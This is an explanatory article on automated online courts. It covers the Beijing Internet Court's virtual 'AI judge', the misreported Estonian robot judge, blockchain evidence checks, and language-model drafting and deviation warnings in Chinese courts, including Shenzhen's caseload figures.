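# Automated online courts: the Beijing Internet Court, Estonia's "AI judge" and appeal to a human judge

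## The two reported AI judges and what was true of them

An automated online court accepts claims over the internet and uses software for part of the work, such as checking forms, sending out documents, searching for similar cases, drafting judgments or, in a few places, issuing binding orders. Two frequently cited examples, the "AI judge" at the Beijing Internet Court and Estonia's "robot judge" for small claims, are wrongly reputed to decide cases without a human. Human judges decide cases at the Beijing court, which opened in September 2018, and Estonia's Ministry of Justice denies that it ever had a project to build a robot judge.

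### Estonia's robot judge

The Estonian story goes back to an article in the magazine Wired of 25 March 2019. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, a summary for British lawyers, reported that justice officials had asked Ott Velsberg, Estonia's chief data officer, to design a system that would decide claims of less than €7,000. The system would analyse legal documents and other relevant information and reach a decision, which a party could then appeal to a human judge. The project was at an early stage, and a pilot on contract disputes would probably start later that year. The summary quotes Velsberg on the size of the civil service ("We want the government to be as lean as possible"), not on the courts.

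The original claim was about a plan, but later reports soon described it as work under way. Four days after Wired, Bournemouth University's *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019) repeated the claim, calling the project perhaps the first attempt to give an algorithm decision-making authority in law. Tangermann, in *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, wrote that the ministry was "officially designing" the judge. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* carried nearly the same text, which described the appeal as an "opportunity to revise" the machine's decisions. The wording matters because an appeal happens only when a party asks for one, while a reader could take "revise" to mean that a judge looks at every case.

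By 10 April, Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*, had told Canadian lawyers about a platform to which both parties would upload their documents, and about "Estonia's adoption of an AI judge". In June, Archip (2019), in *Am fost acasă la primul judecător-robot al lumii!*, told readers of the Romanian newspaper Libertatea that she had visited the world's first robot judge. According to the headline, artificial intelligence was already settling Estonia's simplest civil cases and people contested only 10% of them. Such a figure requires a procedure already in operation, most likely the country's automated debt procedure, though the headline does not name it.

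Later versions of the story were even less accurate. *Your Honor, AI*, in the Harvard International Review, says Estonia developed and piloted the software during 2019. An article on the technology site HackerNoon changed the small civil claims to minor crimes and said the machine decides whether the accused is guilty. The story also reached Malta's justice minister, Owen Bonnici, who did not rule out robot judges for his own country when MaltaToday put the Estonian example to him in *I, Your Honour*.

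The Estonian Ministry of Justice corrected the Wired article almost three years later, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, dated 16 February 2022. It called the article misleading and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. The ministry was not developing a robot judge for small claims or any other court procedure.

The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a court order to pay a debt that is issued on the creditor's statement if the debtor does not object in time. A single department of one courthouse handled all of these orders for the country, about half of all civil cases. Court officials used software that tracked deadlines and generated and sent every document, but they still checked some things by hand, such as the debtor's address. The ministry thought that this procedure, with its few defined steps, could one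 day run by itself. It also wanted to automate procedural decisions in other kinds of case "where possible", and it did not exclude using AI to assist judges. The denial is therefore narrower than its title suggests, because it rules out replacing the judge with a machine but still allows a good deal of automation around the judge.

The ministry's denial that an AI judge ever sat in Estonia is fairly strong evidence, even though the story embarrassed it, because people outside the ministry agree. In an article on AI for the *Yearbook of Estonian Courts 2019*, the technology company Net Group mentioned the Wired story and the worldwide response to it, but described an AI judge as something still "worthwhile to keep thinking about". It named the order for payment as the real forerunner. In the same yearbook, the Supreme Court justice Nele Parrest wrote that AI would probably not replace human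 judges. She went no further than suggesting that people might one day, in certain areas, have a right to appeal from an artificial judge to a human one. The Estonian judge Härmand (2023), in *AI Systems’ Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements*, counted two AI tools in the country's courts, one that transcribes hearings and one that removes personal data from judgments. Neither makes judicial decisions. Cantero Gamito and Gentile (2023), in *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice*, blamed both newspapers and researchers for advertising Estonia as the first country with AI judges. In January 2025 the law firm Ellex, introducing Kendla (2025), *Robot Judge*, still reported no AI judges in use.

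The claim that nobody in government had the ambition is weaker, since it rests on the ministry's word alone. Somebody may well have talked loosely in early 2019 about automating small claims. Estonian law also made the story more plausible, because the legislator had already authorised automated administrative decisions on taxes, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, as Pilving and Mikiver noted in the yearbook. However, agencies make those decisions, and a tax office that sends out an assessment is not judging a dispute between two parties.

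### Beijing's AI judge

Unlike Estonia's "AI judge", the Beijing Internet Court's did exist. Xinhua's *Beijing Internet court launches AI judge* (2019) dates its launch to 27 June 2019, as part of an online service centre for litigants. The state news agency described a female figure on a screen, which the court had made with speech and image synthesis, modelling her voice, facial expressions and movements on a real person. It would take over "repetitive basic work" such as receiving litigants, and guide users through the court's online platform in real time, so that the court's professionals could concentrate on trials. According to Xinhua's fuller version, as the technology advanced, the AI judge would more likely serve as an assistant that answers questions under the guidance of real judges. The text does not describe it finding facts, applying law or giving judgment.

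The Beijing Internet Court's *White Paper on the Application of Internet Technology in Judicial Practice* (2019), published seven weeks after the launch, lists the "AI virtual judge" under litigation services, next to the telephone hotlines. A party selects or types a question and gets an answer in speech and text. At the time, it could answer only 82 questions in four categories.

The misunderstanding came from the name "AI judge" and from the boast that it was "the first of its kind in the world", which Robotics Law Journal traced to the court's vice-president, Li Jingwei, at the launch ceremony. Some reporters were careful. The ABA Journal's *China's all-virtual specialty internet courts look set to expand* kept "AI judge" in quotation marks and gave its tasks as the press release had described them. But in December 2019 the judicial authorities showed journalists the internet court in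 Hangzhou, which is older than the Beijing court, and Courthouse News carried a report of litigants on video chat while an "AI judge" with an on-screen avatar prompted them to present their cases. Prompting a party to speak is a job for a clerk, or at most the chair, but retellings described it as the judge's. Harvard International Review wrote that China's highest court had revealed the use of an AI judge, and added that the internet court was a private, opt-in service on the messaging app WeChat, although the judicial authorities themselves had presented it to journalists.

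Estonian writers also overstated the role of AI in Chinese courts. The Net Group article that disputed the Wired story stated as fact that artificial intelligence runs the hearings in Hangzhou, citing a newspaper piece with "judges are AI" in the headline. Härmand wrote that China had developed its first "robot judges", but two sentences later defined the system as a legal assistant that a judge operates.

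### From claim to judgment

Much of this confusion comes from treating everything a court does as one task. Adjudication means making a binding decision in a legal dispute by finding the facts and applying the law to them. It is only part of a case. Net Group made up a useful example for Estonian judges. Jüri Tamm has his car serviced, and the next day the engine stalls. Another mechanic finds no oil in it. Tamm sues the garage for €3,200 for a new engine and €1,500 for his time and distress, in several pages of free text.

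The court first checks who the parties are, whether they have legal capacity and whether Tamm has paid the fee, to decide whether it can accept the claim. Most of this can be checked in registers and payment records. The next step is service, the formal delivery of the claim to the garage, which starts the deadline for a response. The garage replies that the claim is unfounded and in any case too late. Both sides send in documents. Tamm, who suspects that the owners are moving money out of the company, asks the court to freeze its bank account, and a judge has to rule on that request before the main question is ready to be decided.

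The court turns to the dispute itself only after this. It must decide whether the garage breached the contract and is liable for the breach, whether the breach caused Tamm a loss, whether the garage could foresee that loss, and whether the broken duty was meant to prevent losses of that kind. No register records why the oil was missing, so the judge has to weigh what each side says, perhaps with an expert's help. The judge must also give reasons for the decision. The judgment then binds both parties, and the winner can have it enforced.

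Many claims never require a judge to weigh conflicting accounts, because nobody contests them. If the garage had sent Tamm a bill that he neither paid nor disputed, an order for payment would be enough. An objection is the debtor's statement that the claim is disputed, and it stops the order-for-payment procedure before the court makes an order. An appeal asks a court to review an existing decision. The judge on appeal may conduct a fresh review, deciding the facts and the law anew without deferring to the first decision, or a narrower one. Both safeguards depend on somebody acting in time. A debtor who never received the papers stays silent, just like one who accepts the debt, which is why Härmand says the right to a defence begins with proper service.

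A disputed debt can require someone to weigh evidence, even if the answer is yes or no. If Tamm had refused to pay for the service because of the missing oil, the garage's small debt claim would have raised all the same difficulties as his own lawsuit. Louis Degabriele, president of Malta's Chamber of Advocates, thought artificial intelligence could handle debt cases because few defences are available. "I either owe you money or I don't", he told MaltaToday. But he also said the courts would have twice the work if most of the first decisions were appealed.

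A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance and does not learn from data. It is suited to checking whether a fee has arrived or a deadline has passed. Net Group made a similar distinction, saying that routine steps fit an "if-then-else" pattern but weighing evidence and arguments does not. A language model has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including draft judgments. It can respond to Tamm's rambling pages even though nobody anticipated them.

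At a workshop with Estonian judges in Tartu in March 2023, reported by Cantero Gamito and Gentile, academics doubted that law, which involves interpretation and balancing interests, is compatible with the binary logic all computers run on. This is a strong objection to rule-based systems, because someone would have to write down in advance when a loss is "foreseeable". It is weaker against language models, which run on the same binary hardware but don't require anyone to write that condition. The concern with them is whether a fluent draft rests on a sound assessment of the evidence.

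### Four degrees of automation

Considering the stages of a case separately lets us describe how far a court has automated its work. Four degrees of automation are enough for most purposes.

1. Online filing. Parties file claims, exchange documents and sometimes attend hearings over the internet. Software may check that a form is complete or that the fee has arrived. People do all the deciding.
2. Decision support. Software searches, summarises or recommends while a judge decides and signs. In Net Group's example it lists the conditions for a damages claim and brings up Supreme Court decisions on each.
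3. Drafting for a judge's signature. This is still decision support in the wide sense, but the judge now starts from a finished text. If the judge agrees to freeze the garage's account, the system fills in the ruling, and after the signature it informs the bank.
4. Decision without a judge. The order goes out although no judge has looked at the case. Where no other person has assessed it either, it is a fully automated decision.

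A judge's signature does not reliably separate the third degree from the fourth. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is called automation bias. If a judge signs drafts without reading them, the case is formally in the third degree but in practice in the fourth. Fourth-degree cases also differ, because a court official who is not a judge may still check some of them.

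Beijing's avatar is a guide to online filing, so it belongs to the first degree. Automation in the rest of the court goes up to the third. According to the white paper, software gives judges related cases and generates judgment documents for five types of case with one click, but people, from the individual judge up to the court's trial committee, approve the judgments.

Estonia's robot judge never existed, but it would have been at the fourth degree and handled disputed contract cases, where the work is hardest to automate. The real system nearest to that degree handles undisputed debts. In 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice said that court officials ran the procedure and that its automatically generated documents needed no signature. A year later Härmand called it semi-automated, with human oversight of matters such as jurisdiction and service, and noted that its computer-generated payment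 orders count as judgments for enforcement. A 2026 Latvian law permits the fourth degree by allowing court decisions without individual assessment by a judge.

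## How a case passes through the Beijing Internet Court

The Beijing Internet Court has the same rank as any other district court. According to its 2026 budget, it originated in a plan from a Communist Party reform commission. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, agreed to replace the Beijing Railway Transport Court with the internet court. The internet court has one division that accepts claims, three that try them and a bureau that enforces judgments.

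The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于互联网法院审理案件若干问题的规定* (2018) is the legal basis for online proceedings in the three internet courts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. Under Article 1, every stage normally takes place online, from accepting the claim to announcing the judgment. The court can hold some stages in person if a party asks or the case requires it. The article does not give software any decisions to make.

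### Which cases the court hears

Until 1 November 2025, the court heard most kinds of online dispute for the whole of Beijing, including claims over photographs posted on the internet. New provisions, which China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025) gives in English, then removed several kinds of case from its jurisdiction: online copyright, loans agreed online, product liability for goods bought online, and traditional wrongs committed online, such as damaging someone's reputation. They added disputes about data, personal information and privacy, virtual property, and unfair competition online. The court kept online shopping and service contracts, domain names, and public-interest cases that prosecutors bring.

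The Supreme People's Court wanted ordinary online cases to go to other local courts, and new and complex ones to the internet courts. One would expect the opposite if the Beijing court were meant to decide simple claims automatically. Copyright disputes made up 77.7% of the cases it accepted in its first year, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Internet Court's First Year at a Glance* (2019), and many of them resembled each other. The court no longer hears these disputes, which were its most repetitive category.

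A photographer who sues today would therefore go to an ordinary district court. For example, a list in the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院による「基層人民法院が管轄する第一審知的財産権に係る民事及び行政案件に関する事項」の公布に関する通知* (2025) assigns intellectual property claims in Chaoyang district to the Chaoyang court, whatever the amount. The internet court keeps the claims it had already accepted.

*AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (Cao, China Daily, 2025) reports that the court concluded more than 245,000 cases between September 2018 and September 2025. That is about 35,000 a year. In its first year, the court closed 25,333 cases with 35 judges, or more than 700 per judge, although 105 assistants and clerks helped them. This caseload would explain why the court wanted software for routine work.

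### Filing, mediation and service

In a made-up case from before the change, Chen, a photographer, posts a picture of a mountain lake on a photo-sharing site. A travel agency copies it onto a page that sells tours, without paying her. The Beijing Internet Court's white paper of August 2019 describes the platform she would use, though details may have changed since.

Chen first registers and shows her face to the camera. The software detects the face, extracts its features and compares them with a database of faces. This establishes who is suing but has no bearing on whether she took the photograph.

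She then enters the facts and what she wants from the agency, and uploads her evidence. The software can turn her entries into a statement of claim. By August 2019 it had produced 73,298 statements and other documents for litigants. The platform accepts filings at any hour, and 30% of them arrived at weekends or outside working hours. The court's filing division decides whether to accept the claim.

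Most of the benefit to Chen at this stage comes from not having to travel, and a plain website with a video link would have saved litigants nearly as much time and money. In 77.7% of first-year cases, at least one party was outside Beijing, and the court estimated that each litigant saved 800 yuan and 16 hours of travel.

Before a hearing, a mediator may try to settle the dispute. In its first year the court handled 29,728 mediations, all online, and about 7,100 (23.9%) succeeded. The success rate varies widely by type of case. In September 2026 a vice-president of the court put it at more than 80% for cases involving minors, according to *以“首善担当”回应“国之大者* (2026), a profile of the court in the judiciary's own newspaper, People's Court Daily. Many of these cases probably concern money that children spent on games, and the platform may prefer a refund to a public judgment.

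The newspaper also describes a settlement that shows what a human judge contributes. An elderly man living alone saw a video about earning money online. He kept pressing "confirm" because he believed a video platform was paying him for tasks, but he was actually buying promotion for videos. His written claim explained this in only a few short sentences. The software could have passed on that claim, but the judge learned the important facts by telephoning him before setting a hearing date and asking about his circumstances and how well he had understood the purchase. The judge then negotiated with the platform until it returned 7,135.5 yuan.

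If Chen and the agency don't settle, the agency must receive the claim formally. The court served 95.6% of its documents electronically in the first year. One method is a message that appears even on a locked phone and blocks its use until the recipient presses "confirm". The court treats the receipt as one proof of service. This is better evidence than an unopened email, but it shows only that somebody holding the phone pressed a button, possibly without reading the message. If the number is out of date, the defendant may never learn of the case.

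The agency can then use the platform to draft a defence, an objection to the court's jurisdiction or a claim of its own against Chen. The templates help with the form of these documents, but the agency still has to know which argument to make.

### Evidence and the blockchain

Chen has to prove that the photograph is hers and that the agency used it. Nearly all the evidence in the court's cases is electronic and easy to alter, so the court and several technology companies built the Tianping Chain, or "balance chain", which started on the day the court opened.

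A blockchain is a record that several organisations keep in identical copies. Each new block of entries contains a fingerprint of the previous block, so changing an old entry would break the link to the next block and make that copy differ from the others. In August 2019 the Tianping Chain had 18 nodes, or participating computers.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the photograph from its hash. Hashes are commonly 256 bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different values. Two different files could in theory share a hash, but with a sound function nobody can produce such a pair in practice.

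The court uses this property as follows:

1. Chen stores her photograph, the file *f*, through a service connected to the chain, such as a copyright platform. The system computes the hash *h* = H(*f*) and writes it to the chain with the time. The photograph itself stays off the chain, which keeps it private. Chen receives a storage number.
2. When she sues, she uploads her file, *f′*, together with the storage number.
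3. The software looks up *h*, computes H(*f′*) and compares the two. If they are equal, *f′* is the same file as *f*, and it already existed at the recorded time.
4. The judge decides what the file proves.

A match therefore shows only that the file has not changed since it was stored. Suppose the agency had downloaded Chen's photograph and stored it on the chain a week before she did. Its file would also match, and would carry the earlier date. Chen could cheat too, by editing a screenshot so that her picture appeared on the agency's page and storing the edited version, which would then match at trial. In both cases the chain would have worked correctly, but the evidence would be misleading.

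The court acknowledges in the white paper that a blockchain protects data only after somebody has stored them. It tries to address this by setting admission standards for the services that connect to the chain. If an approved service opens the agency's page and captures it automatically, Chen has less opportunity to doctor the image. This is a real improvement, but it comes from the service's reliability, not from the mathematics. A defendant who suspects an error has to ask how the service captured the page.

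A failed match can mislead too. Many messaging apps compress the pictures people send. The compressed photograph looks the same but is a different file, so it has a different hash. Chen would then need some other way to prove that the picture is hers, even though nobody had forged anything.

Chinese law makes the same distinction between storage and content. Under the Supreme People's Court's Online Litigation Rules, in force nationwide since August 2021, a court may accept that data on a blockchain have not changed since they were stored if the technical check succeeds and no contrary evidence outweighs it. If a party offers evidence or reasons to think the data were already false when they were stored, a judge must examine the claim, considering where the data came from and how they were produced.

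The chain mattered little in actual trials at first. By 8 August 2019 it held more than 6.4 million pieces of evidence, but the court had checked only 1,312 of them, in 218 cases. The court accepted 34,263 cases in its first year, so the chain played a part in fewer than one in a hundred. Of the 218 cases, 43 ended in settlement or withdrawal and 10 in judgment, and the court reported no dispute about authenticity in them. This could mean that a match persuades people not to argue, but it also means that these cases did not test what happens when a defendant seriously challenges the evidence. Such a defendant would be in an awkward position, because the court hearing the objection also helps run the chain.

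### The hearing

Chen and the agency's representative would normally appear before the judge by video. In the first year, 99.1% of hearings took place online, and they lasted 37 minutes on average. The court used the summary procedure, a simplified form of trial usually before a single judge, in 95.2% of cases.

The parties do not always have to be online at the same time. Under the Online Litigation Rules, if everyone agrees, the court can set a period in which each side logs in when it suits them to mediate, exchange evidence or answer questions. The hearing itself can be held this way only if the case is a small claim or falls under the summary procedure, the parties have real difficulty attending at the same time, one of them applies and all consent, and they already agree on the main facts and evidence. Each party then records and uploads a video for every stage of the hearing, because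 written messages alone are not enough.

These limits make sense because it is difficult to question people when each reply arrives a day later. If the agency's manager claimed that Chen had given permission over the telephone, the judge would want to question both of them and follow up on their answers. The procedure works for people who agree about what happened but disagree about the legal result, or only about the price.

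The avatar that the Hangzhou internet court showed journalists in December 2019 went further and took part in a pre-trial meeting. AFP's *Chinese Digital Courts* describes a virtual judge in a black robe, under the national emblem, that asked whether the defendant objected to the plaintiff's blockchain evidence and was told there was no objection. Officials said that human judges monitored the proceedings and made the major rulings. Giving the avatar simple tasks like this was meant to reduce the judges' workload.

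The question in the demonstration suits software because its wording hardly varies and the expected answer is yes or no. But a party who says "no objection" gives up the chance to argue that the evidence was false before it was stored, and may not realise it. A judge who noticed the confusion could explain what the party was giving up, so the officials' arrangement depends on how closely the judge is monitoring. If the party objects, the avatar's task is over and somebody has to rule on the objection.

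Chen's case is simple as long as nobody disputes that a photograph is a work with an author. A real case turned into a dispute over whether an online picture was such a work. In February 2023 a man named Li used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to make a portrait of a young woman, and posted it on social media. A woman named Liu used it to illustrate her poem and removed the watermark with his name. The court registered Li's claim in May and held the first public hearing on 24 August 2023, before a panel of judges.

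The judges read technical material and invited engineers to explain how the program worked. They agreed that Li's choices put enough thought and personal expression into the picture to make it a work of art under copyright law. They held that AI was only his tool, so the copyright belonged to him. *People's Court Daily* calls the case the first of its kind in the world. The question was whether an existing rule covered something new, so no rule written in advance could have settled it. The case took about three months to reach a first hearing, more than twice the court's first-year average for a whole case.

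### Judgment and enforcement

After the hearing, the judge decides the case. Software may have drafted part of the judgment from the case file, which saves the judge some typing, but the judge reviews and revises the text before the platform delivers it. The platform also tracks how long each stage takes and automatically refers an important matter to a more senior level of the court when it runs past its warning period. This tracking lets judges' superiors watch them more closely and puts pressure on judges to finish.

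The average case in the court's first year took 40 days. China Justice Observer compares this with 87.51 days for a judge on the fast track at the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, but the two courts hear different cases. The Hangzhou court is a fairer comparison. Zhou (2022) reports in *Judicial Interpretations of Provisions of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* that its cases averaged 41 days and its hearings 28 minutes up to August 2018, which was 60% faster than traditional trials.

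The Beijing average probably understates how long cases take. According to China Daily's *Beijing Internet Court handles mountains of casework, online* (2019), 34,263 cases had been filed by the end of August 2019, 31,223 of them that year, and nearly 9,000 were still open. An average over closed cases leaves out the open ones, which are likely to include the slowest, and a dispute that needed a full year could hardly appear in it. The average also comes largely from copyright claims, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the court handles the data and privacy disputes it hears now.

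If the agency loses and does not pay, Chen can apply for enforcement. The court's staff can search for the agency's property, interview the parties and transfer money online, with help from shopping platforms such as Taobao and JD.com. The enforcement team includes mediators, because an agreement to pay in instalments is often more useful to the winner than a claim on an empty account. According to the court's figures, the losing side complied without enforcement in 98% of first-year cases. That figure was also early, since a winner in China has two years to apply for enforcement.

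### Appeal and small claims

Chen or the agency normally has 15 days after service of the judgment to appeal. Under Article 3 of the 2025 provisions, appeals from an internet court go to an intermediate court in the same city, or to a specialised court if the case belongs to its field. A copyright case in Beijing goes to the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. The software transfers the file in about 30 seconds. Human judges then examine the facts and the law on the points the appellant raises, and their judgment is final.

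Nobody appealed in 98.3% of the court's first-year cases. The court presents this as a sign of its efficiency, and it may well reflect some satisfaction with the judgments. But the figure doesn't measure how many judgments were wrong, because people also accept a wrong decision when the sum is too small to justify an appeal. The figure may also include cases that ended in settlement or withdrawal, which left nothing to appeal.

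Under China's Civil Procedure Law, judgments made under the small-claims procedure cannot be appealed. Since 2022 this procedure has covered simple claims for money of up to half the average yearly wage in the province, or up to twice that wage if both parties agree to use it. It excludes disputes over who owns something. If the agency admitted that it had copied Chen's photograph and argued only about the fee, the first judgment in her case could be final. If it claimed that the photograph was its own, the small-claims procedure would probably not apply, and either side could appeal as usual.

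The loser in a small claim can still ask the court that decided the case to reopen it. This is much narrower than an appeal, because the applicant must establish a legal ground, such as new evidence that would overturn the judgment, before the court will rehear the case.

The lack of an ordinary appeal in small claims matters more when many claims look alike. The Beijing court now combines what it calls model litigation with the small-claims procedure, People's Court Daily reports. It tries one case fully to settle the legal rule, then resolves similar disputes in batches. A lawyer for an internet platform praised the method as fast and cheap. If the model case follows the ordinary procedure, a party can appeal it and have the rule corrected. In the later small-claims cases, a judge might apply the rule to someone whose circumstances are different, and that person would have no ordinary appeal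 to a higher court.

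## How Chinese courts use software to draft judgments

Judges throughout China now have drafting software like the Beijing Internet Court's. According to a 2023 report on court technology cited in *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick 2026), more than 97% of Chinese courts used software that suggests similar cases, 98% used generative AI and 91% used sentencing tools. The 98% probably includes simple programs that fill in templates, because Shenzhen's courts claim that in 2024 they built China's first judicial assistance system with specialised language models. The percentages are shares of courts, so they don't show how often judges use the software.

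National rules require a judge to decide every case, but how much the judge contributes in practice depends on what they have read and decided before the software produces a draft.

### From the case file to the draft

Suppose a bank lent Wang 100,000 yuan. She repaid 40,000, and the bank sues for the other 60,000 with interest. Wang says she gave the loan officer another 20,000 in cash and submits a photograph of a handwritten receipt. A drafting tool would be used on many cases like this one. Chinese courts concluded about 4.79 million first-instance disputes over loans in 2025, more than any other kind of civil case, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026.

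A full drafting system would handle the file in five steps:

1. It sorts the scanned documents and copies the parties' names, the sums, the dates and the interest rate into fields.
2. It searches for earlier judgments with similar facts.
3. It proposes the statutes that apply, here the rules on repayment and interest.
4. It produces the text. An older program inserts the fields into a template, while a language model can also write the reasons.
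5. It compares the result with past outcomes and warns if the judgment is unusual.

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) encourage courts to develop tools for all five.

An error in the first step can pass through all the others. If the software fails to read the handwritten receipt, it will record a debt of 60,000 yuan. It will then find cases in which borrowers stopped paying, propose the statutes those cases applied, and write a fluent judgment for the bank. The judge can catch the mistake only by checking the photograph in the file, which is work the software was supposed to save.

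The third step has its own weakness. Sprick describes the results of LawBench, a Chinese set of tests for legal AI, as bleak. The models were remarkably good at predicting sentences and calculating damages in criminal cases, but did much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it accurately. A draft could therefore reach a typical result for the wrong legal reason, and a judge who checks only whether the result looks right would miss the error.

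The list leaves out the decision about who wins. In *JUSTICE*, Wu, Zhang and Li (2026) criticise earlier drafting methods for skipping the step in which a human judge forms a preliminary conclusion. Their research system retrieves statutes and a precedent, generates such a conclusion itself and then writes the document. This may well improve the text, but the software would have generated a conclusion about Wang's cash payment before the judge saw the draft. If the judge entered the conclusion first, the software would only have to write the reasons for it.

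### Warnings about unusual judgments

Article 10 of the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions encourages software that gives early warning when a judgment deviates from the usual standard. The English translation is hard to follow, but the Chinese text plainly refers to how far a judgment departs from others.

A simple version of such a warning needs only three numbers. Let *x* be the result the judge proposes, *m* the average result in similar cases and *s* the standard deviation, which measures how widely those results usually spread. The software computes

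*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

and issues a warning if *z* is above, say, 2 or below −2. If courts in similar cases awarded penalty interest of 12% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and Wang's judge awards 8%, then *z* = (8 − 12) / 1 = −4, and the judge gets a warning.

The judge may have made a mistake, or may have reduced the interest because the bank never explained the penalty clause to Wang. The calculation gives −4 in both cases. If nobody had noticed the receipt and the judge had ordered Wang to repay the full 60,000 yuan, the calculation would have produced no warning, because most such cases end in an order to repay in full. Such a warning can catch a typing error or a corrupt favour, but it is a poor test of whether the court found the facts correctly.

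The average also depends on which cases count as similar. If the software compares Wang only with borrowers whose banks had failed to explain the clause, the average might be 8%. Choosing which features to compare involves a legal judgment about which facts matter, and somebody has to make it.

The opinions list the warnings under court management, separately from the tools that help a judge with a case. Senior judges in China already supervise individual cases closely. According to the 2026 work report, court presidents and heads of division reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, when the courts concluded 36.2 million. The Supreme People's Court is also moving all courts onto one national platform, and wants supervision to shift from checking cases afterwards to issuing warnings while they are still open. The warnings may therefore serve more to alert a judge's superiors than to help the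 judge correct a draft.

### From case search to language models

Chinese courts began with search and checking tools. *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) dates the Supreme People's Court's first system for suggesting similar cases, Faxin, to 2016. In 2017 the Shanghai High Court introduced its "206 system", which helped judges and also managed and oversaw their work. Cui (2017), then the court's president, presented AI as the next step after big data and the internet in modernising Shanghai's courts, in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*. Later platforms in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin automated part of the oversight of judges' work.

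By 2022 the tools had spread across the country. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the national system screened cases for references, recommended laws, drafted documents and flagged possible human errors in verdicts. Xu Jianfeng, head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, said the system reached the desk of every working judge.

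In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, also called Faxin. Sprick lists four sources of training data: almost 160 million published judgments, a smaller database of selected and edited cases, a legal library, and an internal service where court staff ask questions about the law. By March 2026 the database held more than 5,300 selected cases, and the internal service had given about 890,000 answers. The smaller sources contain what the court regards as good answers, but the published judgments also include judges' mistakes. No LawBench result is available for the model, so how well it drafts is unknown.

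### Shenzhen's language-model system

The courts of Shenzhen, a technology centre of about 17 million people, started using their own system in June 2024. It covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing and document review to the hearing and the written judgment, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026), a South China Morning Post report based on the court's own announcement. Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, reported that the system follows the Supreme People's Court's templates, proofreads the text, and has cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes.

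*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) examines how judges in Shenzhen draft judgments with a language model. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect judges to keep making the initial decision however good the models become, because judges remain accountable for the outcome.

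The order leaves the choice of winner to a person, which is safer than having the system propose the result. But it may also lead judges to reflect less, because someone who has to write out the reasons for a decision sometimes finds that they don't justify it. Suppose Wang's judge doubts the cash payment at first. Without the language model, the judge would have to explain in writing why a signed receipt is not enough, and might have a change of mind while doing so. The model will produce that explanation at once, and would produce an equally smooth argument that the receipt *is* enough if the judge had leaned the other way. Liu told the HKU Bulletin (2025) that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want".

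This problem differs from automation bias because the judge makes the mistake first and the software then supplies arguments for it. Liu and Li's own experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence of the effect. Automation bias can still occur earlier, because the Shenzhen system also helps review the documents, and a judge's initial decision may already rest on a summary that left out the receipt.

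### The rise to 744 cases per judge

Zheng reports that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. The Kazakh news agency Kazinform, relaying the same newspaper, gives a national average of 354. It also reports that Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, said in March 2026 that 23 courts in 11 provinces were using the Shenzhen model. The court's vice-president, Kuang Xiaohua, said that while others debated whether AI belonged in trials, Shenzhen had given a practical answer.

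The figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024, and hence a rise of 50%. But an earlier count, in a news report republished by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), was 1,173 judges in Shenzhen and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 per judge. By that count, the rise to 744 would be about 25%, half as much. The two counts may cover different years or define a case differently.

A change in national practice could also have affected the count. Until 2025, Chinese courts tried to mediate many disputes before registering them as cases, but they now register first and mediate afterwards. The Supreme People's Court removed successfully mediated disputes from both years before comparing its national totals. If Shenzhen did not, some of its extra cases are disputes that it would previously have settled without counting.

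Even a perfect count could not isolate the software's effect. More people may have sued, or the court may have lost judges, hired assistants or asked everyone to work later. The number of cases that courts concluded nationwide rose by 8.9% in 2025, so some increase was likely anyway. Comparing Shenzhen with the national average would not isolate the effect either, because its judges were already handling far more cases in 2024 than the average judge did in 2025.

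A control group would help. If *S* is the number of cases per judge in Shenzhen and *C* the number in similar courts without the system, a better estimate of the effect is

(*S*₂₀₂₅ − *S*₂₀₂₄) − (*C*₂₀₂₅ − *C*₂₀₂₄).

The first bracket, Shenzhen's gain, is 249 cases per judge. If comparable courts had gained 100, the estimated effect of the system would be only 149. The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the software, and 2024 is an awkward baseline because Shenzhen's judges had the system for half of that year. Courts could get a better estimate by choosing at random which of them get the system first during the planned expansion to dozens more cities.

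By a rough calculation, faster drafting probably explains only part of the rise. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has about four hours for each of 495 cases, or about two hours and forty minutes for each of 744. Saving 55 minutes on one document per case would raise the yearly total from 495 to about 640. If the court's figures are right, the remaining hundred or so cases have other causes, such as the system's other functions, simpler cases, longer days or less attention to each file.

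None of this measures the quality of the judgments, because a case counts as finished even if the judgment is wrong. To compare quality, experienced judges could check a sample of judgments from before and after the change against the case files, without knowing which ones a language model had drafted. They would look for invented facts, wrong statutes and unanswered arguments from the losing side. The Supreme People's Court reports that appeals fell nationally in 2025, but that covers courts with and without the Shenzhen system, and appeal rates are as poor a guide to errors here as in Beijing.

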